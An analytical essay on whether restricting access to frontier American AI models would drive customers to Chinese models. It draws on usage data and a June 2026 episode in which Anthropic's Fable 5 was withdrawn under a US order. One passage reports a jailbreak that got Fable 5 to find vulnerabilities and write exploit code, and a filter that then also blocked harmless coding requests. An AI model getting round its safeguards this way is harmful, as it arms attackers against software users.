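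The best evidence on the research benefit is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

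METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

If Anthropic's pace doubled, a rival that kept to the old pace would need a year to match six months of Anthropic's progress, so the lead would grow by about six months every year. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the old rate, which would add a little over three months a year. Either figure is large compared with a lead of four to eight months, though Chinese labs are presumably also using AI to speed up their research.

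But Anthropic got this speed-up while selling its models. It released Fable 5 in June, was still selling Fable models during METR's visit, and released Fable 5.2 in November. A company can use a model in its own laboratory whether or not it sells it. METR's finding is a reason to have the best model, but anyone arguing for restricting public access has to show what further advantage that would bring.

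Closure would also deny rivals the research help that Anthropic gets from Claude. This may be the best reason for closure, because the October safeguards hardly limit this help. A Chinese engineer who asks Claude to debug a training program doesn't need to see its hidden reasoning. If AI really is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, a Chinese lab with steady access to Claude could gain some of the same acceleration, though not all of it, because Anthropic's researchers also have unreleased models and far more chips for testing ideas. If other American assistants were also unavailable, a lab that lost Claude would fall back on its own models, so its loss would be the difference between a frontier assistant and one that is several months older.

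Restriction would also free the chips that now serve customers. How much this would add depends on the share of a company's computing power that goes to customers, and METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusion.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses half its chips to serve customers. If it stopped serving them all, it could double the computing power available for research. Withholding one model would free much less, since many customers would switch to its older models, which also use chips. The developer would also lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips. More experiments would surely help an accelerating lab, but extra chips may not be what it needs most, since faster growth in training computing did not cause the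 speed-up METR found.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to more complicated work. Outsiders also can't check the central estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions limit what the public can learn, but they protect Anthropic's research methods without turning away customers.

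## The argument that restriction would move users to Chinese models

A company that withholds a model from Chinese labs usually withholds it from paying customers too. The case against restriction concerns what those customers would do next, and it has five premises:

1. Users who lose an American model will replace it instead of waiting for it to return.
2. The replacement will be Chinese.
3. The users will not come back when the American model does.
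4. The lost revenue will slow American labs.
5. The gained users will strengthen Chinese labs.

The argument can fail at any of these points. For example, American firms might lose many foreign customers but keep their whole lead if investors covered the lost revenue and Chinese labs earned little from their new users.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, published July 1 on the national security site Lawfare. They argue that when Washington shows it can cut off access overnight, foreign governments and businesses learn that "depending on American AI is itself a risk" and look for alternatives. RANE similarly warned that limits on the release and export of frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

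Two other critics of access limits don't predict that paying customers would leave. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA argued in August that trying to "silo access" to AI would convince authoritarian states to build frontier AI without American input. Giulia Neaher told Chen and LaMattina that bad actors would get the same abilities from open models in nine months to a year. If that forecast is right, customers who lost access to a model would also have an equally good open one within about a year.

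### Replacing a model or waiting for it

A business whose product stops working when a model disappears needs a replacement quickly, and many developers have prepared for this. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single API, lets developers name a backup model in case their first choice is unavailable. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that four popular apps on OpenRouter, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. If such an app loses one model, it can send more requests to the others.

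Other customers would find the move harder because developers adapt their instructions, or prompts, to a particular model. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications that relied on discontinued models, cites evidence that prompts lose substantial accuracy on a different model unless reworked. It also found that some applications failed without alerting anyone, because their error handling caught the failure and displayed it as if it were the model's answer.

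*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that companies use different formats for connecting models to external tools, so a customer that switches suppliers has to write an adapter. A shared standard called MCP reduces that work, but stored memories and document collections remain expensive to move.

Economists call such obstacles switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds signs of them in OpenRouter's prices. In mid-2025, closed models processed about 80% of the platform's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, although open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. The paper concludes that customers were paying for reliability, integration and not having to switch. Some may instead have needed the extra performance. Either way, the obstacles did not prevent switching for long, since the open models' share grew quickly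 over the following year.

Customers are more likely to replace a model if the interruption is long and the model is already part of their business. A firm that needs three weeks of engineering to switch properly would probably wait out a ten-day suspension but not a six-month one. A delayed release does not interrupt the customer's software, which keeps working with the model it already uses.

### Which model they would choose

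Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the most readily available alternatives are Chinese and open. As evidence that Chinese companies saw an opening, they note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. However, Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order could have affected only when Z.ai released it and how Z.ai advertised it.

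The closest substitute for an American model may be another model from the same company. Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as the new model replaced it, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. If these customers lost the newest Claude, many would presumably go back to the previous one. That inference is shaky because it rests on one release and assumes that a withdrawal would simply reverse the pattern, but Fradkin's finding is one of the few pieces of direct evidence about where customers go.

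A defender of the market argument could reply that all American companies share this risk. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order to Anthropic. A German manufacturer would therefore get little protection from the next order by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI.

That manufacturer still has options outside China. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves mention the Japanese lab Sakana, which markets its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The manufacturer could also use an American open-weight model. Neaher wants Washington to support open models at home, and Rostoum complains in a CEPA article that the United States restricts its own labs from releasing competitive ones.

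For now, customers who want the strongest downloadable model usually get a Chinese one. Chinese labs released the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026, according to Hugging Face data cited in Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Researchers also favor Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single family of models, with Alibaba's Qwen alone making up nearly half.

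DeepSeek's R1 became popular around the world in January 2025 despite China's political censorship. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had predicted that censorship would prevent Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level. A legal ban would be a bigger obstacle than censorship, and CEPA described a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would stop an American company from switching to those models, but not a German manufacturer.

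### What the 61% figure counts

Graylin and Rosenwasser's main statistic is that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage "among the top models" in 2026. The two percentages have different denominators, because the second covers only usage among the top models.

The early figure matches OpenRouter's own data. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) found that Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of the platform's tokens in one week of late 2024. The later figure comes from *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026), which reports that Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that went to the ten most-used models in a week of February 2026. The article presents this as a share of all consumption, but it also gives the platform's weekly total as about 12.1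 trillion tokens. The Chinese models in the top ten therefore had about 44% of the total. Less popular Chinese models would raise that share by an unknown amount.

It was also an unusual week. MiniMax's M2.5 model nearly tripled its traffic to 2.45 trillion tokens, partly because two programming tools, Kilo Code and Cline, were offering it for free. If M2.5's traffic had stayed at the previous week's level, Chinese models would have had 52% of the top ten's traffic.

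| Period | Chinese share | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2%, open-weight models only | All OpenRouter tokens |
| Average, November 2024 to November 2025 | 13%, open-weight models only | All OpenRouter tokens |
| One week in February 2026 | 61% | The ten most-used models |
| The same week | At least 44% | All OpenRouter tokens |
| Summer 2026 | More than 60% | All OpenRouter tokens |
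| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | US companies on OpenRouter |
| Highest week up to early July 2026 | 46% | US companies on OpenRouter, CNBC's figures |
| July 2026 | About 60% | US companies on OpenRouter, Bloomberg's figures |

The two July figures for US companies are hard to reconcile. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* reports CNBC's peak of 46%, which dates from July 7. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figure and an estimate of 63% for the first week of July. The sources probably define a US company differently. Both figures show a large increase from 2025.

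US models can lose market share without being used less. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* that US models went from roughly 70% of OpenRouter's traffic to about 30% in a year. But the platform had grown to more than 20 trillion tokens a week, so the US share was about six trillion. In February 2025, all the models on OpenRouter together had processed less than one trillion a week, going by the growth rate Gülen reports, so much of the Chinese gain was new use.

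OpenRouter also represents only part of the market. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that the platform's customers are more often independent developers and startups watching their costs than large companies. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualized revenue at $140 million in July 2026, from a fee of about 5%. That implies customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's annualized revenue a year earlier.

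### Tokens and spending

In an opinion piece, the investor Minevich wrote that Anthropic accounted for about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending. If both figures are right, the average Claude token cost about seven times as much as the average token from other developers. Chinese developers accounted for most of the tokens but split the other half of the spending with OpenAI, Google and others.

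Asplund reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as use of Chinese models grew, because the platform takes 5% of the price of each token and Chinese models' tokens are cheaper.

Chinese models look even weaker in spending data from ordinary American businesses. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. In July 2026, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Of the businesses that spent anything on AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that host open models, up from 4.5% in January. According to Nolan, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet noticeably reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

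The 6.1% is not the market share of Chinese models, because the hosting platforms also serve models from other countries and the figure excludes companies that run Qwen on their own computers. Still, anyone who says America is losing the market should specify whether they mean tokens or money, because the two measures lead to very different conclusions.

### Why developers had already moved

Most of the shift among developers came before any American company withdrew a frontier model from the public, so it was not a reaction to a suspension. Park reports that Chinese models accounted for at least 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week from February 8, four months before the June order.

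Price is a better explanation. In February, a million output tokens cost $1.10 from the Chinese model M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. Gülen reports that M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified and Claude scored 80.8%, though this is one of the public tests that tend to overstate Chinese models' ability. Developers also respond to free tokens. After Tencent and Nvidia each offered a model for free, total use on OpenRouter rose by about 150% in a week, according to Sinolytics.

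One finding seems to contradict this. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They concluded that demand depends little on price. But expensive models also tend to be better, so comparing different models understates how much price matters. Fradkin points out that measuring the response properly would require tracking how use of a single model changes when its price changes.

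Open weights gave companies another reason to move, because they could train the models further on their own material. Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Qwen for work previously done with Claude. Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has invested in, built its new model on Kimi K3. Both announcements came in August, after the suspension, but Nolan cites lower cost, specialization and better results on legal tasks as the reasons, and does not list fear of another withdrawal.

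The reply is that a withdrawal gives customers a new reason to leave. Customers who left for a lower price had work that a cheaper model could do. Those who stayed with Claude had turned down far cheaper alternatives for a year, and they provide much of the revenue. An order that makes American models unreliable could cause them to leave too.

Customers whose access to Claude was suspended would presumably still need the quality they were paying for. Many would try another American model first, or keep using Claude and prepare a Chinese open model as a backup. A company can download the weights, test them and leave them unused, which gives the Chinese developer neither tokens nor money. The defense contractor Palantir went further and urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate", as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. After one suspension, most companies will probably settle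 for a backup. Repeated suspensions would make it easier to justify switching completely.

### Consumers

American apps have far more users than Chinese ones outside China. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

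| App | Developer | Users | Area counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week, November 2026 | World |
| Gemini | Google | Over 1 billion a month, August 2026 | World |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 419 million, September 2026 | China |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million a month, first half of 2026 | China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 130 million a month, first half of 2026 | China |

The Chinese figures come from the research firm QuestMobile, as reported in 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) for Doubao and 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) for the other two. Counts vary widely by method. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) gives Doubao 528 million users in June, including users of its website. That is more than the 499 million QuestMobile counted for all of China's AI apps in May, as reported in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026).

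Most of the people in these Chinese counts are not customers that US companies could lose through a new American restriction, since OpenAI already keeps ChatGPT out of China. US and Chinese companies are competing for users in other countries.

The best evidence on those users comes from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study by the research organization RAND. It used estimates of visits from 135 countries to the websites of 20 American and Chinese AI services. DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025. Monthly visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to American services kept rising throughout, so R1 seems mostly to have brought in additional use.

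By August 2025 the Chinese share had fallen back to about 6%, and American services had 93%. The data leave out phone apps, APIs and downloaded models, and Wang and Siler-Evans think they probably understate Chinese use. The data are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports faster growth across regions since ChatGPT's launch, but that growth does not show what share its rivals have.

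The gains differed by country. Chinese services rose from 5.1% to 35.3% of visits in Yemen, but only from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. The largest increases were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smaller ones were mainly in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia. Poorer countries tended to have higher Chinese shares after R1, though the correlation with income was weak.

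Price affects consumers' choice of model less than developers', because every major service has a free version. About 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing when Wang and Siler-Evans of RAND did their research. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, more than 100 million were paying by December 2026, but that still left over 90% on free plans. Wang and Siler-Evans think quality had been the main barrier to using Chinese models, and that people tried DeepSeek once it was good enough.

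### Losing the newest model and losing all of them

Most consumers would probably not notice if the newest American model disappeared. American companies mostly restrict what free users get, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe or help with a letter does not need the most capable model.

Even businesses made limited use of the newest model. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. According to Nolan, Kharazian's explanation is that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. The figures may understate eventual demand, because Fable 5 was less than three months old and Anthropic had suspended it for part of that time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was newer and half the price, already accounted for a quarter of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI.

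*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies Keep4o, a movement of people who wanted OpenAI to keep its older GPT-4o model. It argues that people develop habits and expectations around one model, and that these do not automatically transfer to another model that can do the same work. Withdrawing a familiar model could therefore upset more consumers than withholding a new one.

If users lost access to all American models, however, many would very likely move to Chinese ones, especially in countries with no strong models of their own. A student in Kenya who lost ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same day would need a replacement, and DeepSeek is free. Wang and Siler-Evans also found that Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they support.

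Chinese companies might have trouble serving all the users who switched. After Kimi K3 attracted attention in July, Moonshot cut back some consumer services because it lacked computing power and gave priority to paying users, according to 杜 and 罗. It would struggle to absorb even a small part of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. The June order also covered two models, so a prediction about what would happen if users lost every American model is weak evidence about the effects of an order like that.

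### Whether customers would return

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June order caused a loss of trust that will be "difficult to repair", even though the government reversed it. How hard it is to switch models could support or weaken their argument. If switching is easy, customers leave quickly but can return just as quickly. Few customers leave during a short interruption if switching is hard, but those who leave during a long one face the same difficulty coming back.

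Consumers who switch to a new AI model do switch back. DeepSeek lost much of its new market share within months of R1's release. Alibaba's Qwen app grew from 72 million monthly users in January 2026 to 322 million in February, during a holiday period when Chinese companies were handing out cash to attract users. 杜 and 罗 report that it then fell to between 170 and 190 million.

Developers can be more loyal, at least to the first model that solves a problem for them. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher rate than among people who started later. The pattern was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute this to customers building their systems around the first model that can do a job, which leaves them little reason to switch.

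If they are right, the effect of a restriction depends on how long it lasts compared with the US lead, which was four to eight months in 2026. A two-month restriction would normally end before any Chinese model could match the withheld one. A restriction that outlasted the lead could let a Chinese developer offer a new ability to the public first and keep the customers who needed it.

Users who leave may return. In the same data, some users left DeepSeek's models and came back a few months later, apparently after trying the alternatives. A company that has trained its own product on Chinese weights will be harder to win back, but it could still change models, as Harvey did when it chose Kimi after building on closed American models.

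### What American labs would lose

Developing a frontier model costs about the same however many people use it, so each additional customer helps spread the expense. Wang and Siler-Evans think American companies will probably need revenue from a broad international user base to cover these fixed costs. Rostoum argues in a CEPA article that whoever has the most computing power will very likely win the AI race. If so, revenue matters mainly because it pays for chips and data centers.

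Losing revenue might not slow research immediately, since American labs have often spent far more than they earned. In 2024, OpenAI was on track to lose $5 billion to $8 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to figures that Wang and Siler-Evans cite, and investors were covering the difference. Investors could also cover the losses of a company that lost some customers to a restriction.

But investors put up that money because they expect large sales later. If they thought Washington might cut off a company's foreign customers at any time, they would presumably want better terms or invest less. Graylin and Rosenwasser already see danger in the roughly $725 billion that large technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 while revenues lagged behind. The concern about investment is plausible, but its importance depends on how much revenue a restriction would remove.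 Withholding one new model would cost a company less than that model's sales, because some customers would buy its older models instead.

### What Chinese labs would gain

More users can bring a Chinese lab money, information about how people use its models, and influence over technical standards. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), China as a whole also benefits because cheap open models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and the experience gained there strengthens China's AI and manufacturing. But this happens largely within China's own industry, so it does not depend much on whether foreign users, such as a bank in Brazil, give up Claude.

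Chinese labs have not grown rich from the popularity of their models. DeepSeek had revenue of about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026 and lost roughly $106 million, according to figures Nolan reports. Anyone can host its models without paying it, and customers who run the weights privately don't send it any data either. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it remains uncertain whether Chinese developers can turn the adoption of open models into lasting businesses.

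There are signs that they can. DeepSeek's revenue for those seven months was about ten times its total for 2025, and its API business had a gross margin of nearly 83%, so it earns a good profit on the customers who do pay. Nolan reports that Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from Kimi K3 on their clouds. Even if Moonshot got 30%, the cloud company would keep 70% of what each customer paid. Anthropic would lose the sale, but most of the money would go to an American company that builds data centers.

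A Chinese lab also can't use extra revenue as freely as an American one, because it has trouble buying enough good chips. Revenue from new foreign customers would help it pay researchers and rent what computing power it can find, but serving some of those customers' requests would use scarce chips that it needs for its own experiments.

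## What happened when US models were withheld in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. No frontier model had been withdrawn from the public this way before, so the episode is the closest thing to a test of how customers and competitors respond when one is. But it was short, and the government did not intend it to slow Chinese labs.

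### From release to withdrawal

Customers took up Fable 5 quickly. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many developers' models. Over Fable 5's first four days, those customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg (2026), working from a copy of the letter, reported that he barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the deemed-export rule, the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models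 for everyone, while keeping its other models on sale.

The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters requiring licenses for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one as broad as the directive to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Export-control experts told Reuters that customers use AI models remotely and that the regulations don't control remote access, so the department may have lacked the authority to issue the directive (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic objected publicly but complied.

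### Why the government acted

Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

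Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak. But if its results are right, the order withheld an ability that people in China could already get from a Chinese model.

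The government did consider China, but as a possible user of the models. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them, Reuters reported. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* linked the order to concern that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Neither concern is about Chinese labs training on Claude's answers. If the government had been trying to prevent that, it probably would not have left Opus 4.8 on sale.

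### How the models came back

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for an approved list of organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the worry was misuse, because the government could vet the few organizations that used Mythos but not the members of the public who used Fable.

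The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1, with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 before paying extra. Some developers called this a bait and switch, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of how the suspension affected developers. The order was probably not the main reason for the limits, since Anthropic had said at launch that it would remove Fable 5 from subscription plans on June 23 and charge by use until it had enough capacity.

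Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that data retention rules hampered Fable's adoption and attributes them to the Trump administration, but Anthropic itself had announced on June 9 that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days. Some of Fable 5's drawbacks were therefore there from the start, so its slow sales after July are weak evidence that the suspension drove customers away.

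### Foreign staff and the GPT-5.6 preview

The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. They regained access to Mythos 5, the company's best model, on June 26, after two weeks without it. Unlike a company's own decision to withhold a model, the order kept some of the company's researchers from using it, which if anything would have slowed the American side.

Within hours of the shutdown, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Few people move to another country over a two-week inconvenience, and the government exempted Anthropic's staff before it restored public access. More likely, some foreign researchers will hesitate to take jobs at American labs, an effect that would take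 much longer to appear.

In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI began a 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6, which was still running on July 5 (Evans, 2026). OpenAI said that such reviews were not sustainable. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so customers kept the access they already had.

The delay does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. Its annualized revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion, and Hammond's sources credited the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI might have earned a little more without the delay, but customers evidently still wanted the model when it was released.

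### Whether developers moved to GLM-5.2

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched its GLM-5.2 model the day after Anthropic's shutdown. Z.ai's founder called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed the new model's openness (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). According to Gordon, the company wrote on social media that a few rules should not be enough to take the most advanced AI away from people without warning.

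Most developers had to wait a few more days for GLM-5.2, which became available through an API on June 16. Z.ai published the weights on June 17. The model had 744 billion parameters and came second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long programming jobs, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Vercel put its price at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's.

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM-5.2 took most of the share that Anthropic lost on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The study calculated each developer's weekly share of prompt tokens, the text that customers send to a model, from OpenRouter's daily figures.

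| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change from first to last week, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.7 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −3.0 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 |
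| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Sum of these | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.2% | −4.6 |

The study measures Anthropic's loss of 3.1 percentage points in its share of OpenRouter traffic from the week Fable 5 came out. Compared with the week before the launch, the loss was 1.5 points. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's models received more traffic at the end of June than before the launch, despite their smaller share. They received about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch, 6 trillion in launch week and 5.6 trillion in the last week of June.

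Changes of three or four points were also common that month. No DeepSeek or MiniMax models had been withdrawn, but DeepSeek's share fell by 4.4 points in the week of Fable 5's launch, and MiniMax's rose by 3.6 points that week and fell by 4 the next.

The table overstates Z.ai's rise. It gives the company 0% in early June, but the study's daily data show its older model, GLM-5.1, receiving about 63 billion tokens a day, or 1.8% of the traffic. The row appears to count only GLM-5.2, whose daily figures add up to roughly the 6.7% shown for late June. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose from 1.8% in the first week to about 8% in the third, then fell to about 7%.

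The totals suggest that other rows may be incomplete in the same way as Z.ai's. In the first week, the eight developers' shares leave only 0.2% for everyone else, although the study covers 446 models and the table omits Alibaba and Moonshot. By the last week, they leave 4.8%.

If the table is roughly right, the five Chinese developers in it had 66.8% of the traffic before Fable 5's launch and 65.8% at the end of June. Much of Z.ai's gain must have come from other Chinese models. Even if all of the unexplained 4.8% went to Chinese models, their combined share would have risen by less than four points.

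The daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones. For three days after Fable 5 disappeared, OpenRouter offered GLM-5.1 but not yet GLM-5.2. Z.ai's traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 became available, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. The new model clearly caused the jump, but the suspension may still have made developers more eager to try it, since GLM-5.1 was a much weaker substitute for Fable.

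But new open models usually get a rush of users. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that launches on OpenRouter attract large-scale testing, and that token use then surges and settles at a higher level. Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because Moonshot released it on July 16, when Fable 5 was back on sale. By the last full day of July, K3 ranked eighth by tokens on Vercel's gateway. GLM-5.2 had ranked eleventh in the last week of June and seventh on its best days. The two models ranked similarly, so GLM-5.2 probably did not need the suspension to succeed.

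### Spending and use after the suspension

Vercel's data are better evidence than the OpenRouter study because they include spending and continue after Fable 5's return. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway was 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% in July. This fits the suspension, but Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, so the dip may be ordinary variation. Total spending rose by 27% in June, so spending on Anthropic's models grew by about 19%, even though its newest model was unavailable for more than half the month.

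Open-weight models' share of spending stayed below 4% from April to June. It more than doubled to 8.6% in July, and Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of that growth, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The rise could be a delayed effect of the suspension, and so a sign of lasting harm, if customers tested GLM-5.2 in June and began paying for substantial use in July. There is some support for this, since the number of customers trying GLM-5.2 initially grew much faster than their token use.

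Anthropic's share of spending rose in July, while Google accounted for most of the decline among the four largest American labs. If fear of another withdrawal had been driving customers to Chinese models, Anthropic should have lost at least as much share as Google.

Larger shifts in use came before and after the suspension. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. Open-weight models' combined share then rose from 28.4% on June 24 to 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Fable 5 was on sale for nearly all of that period. On OpenRouter, use of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August, Asplund reports. The suspension may have contributed a little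 to this growth, but the low prices and rapid improvement of open models explain it better.

When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on the gateway went back almost exactly to the level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned but came from different customers. However, the model had been available for only four days in June, so most of a full month's users were bound to be new even if every early customer had stayed. Vercel does not give the share of June's teams that came back, which is needed to work out how many customers Anthropic lost.

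### Anthropic's losses

*Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only about 72 hours and businesses had not yet built much on it. The revenue figures support this. Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but then rebounded. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, Hammond reports.

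At the July rate, Anthropic earned about $178 million a day. If Fable 5 had brought in 11% of that, which was its share among the business customers that Ramp tracks, Anthropic would have lost about $350 million over 18 days without it, or half a percent of a year's revenue. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many customers would have paid for Opus 4.8 instead.

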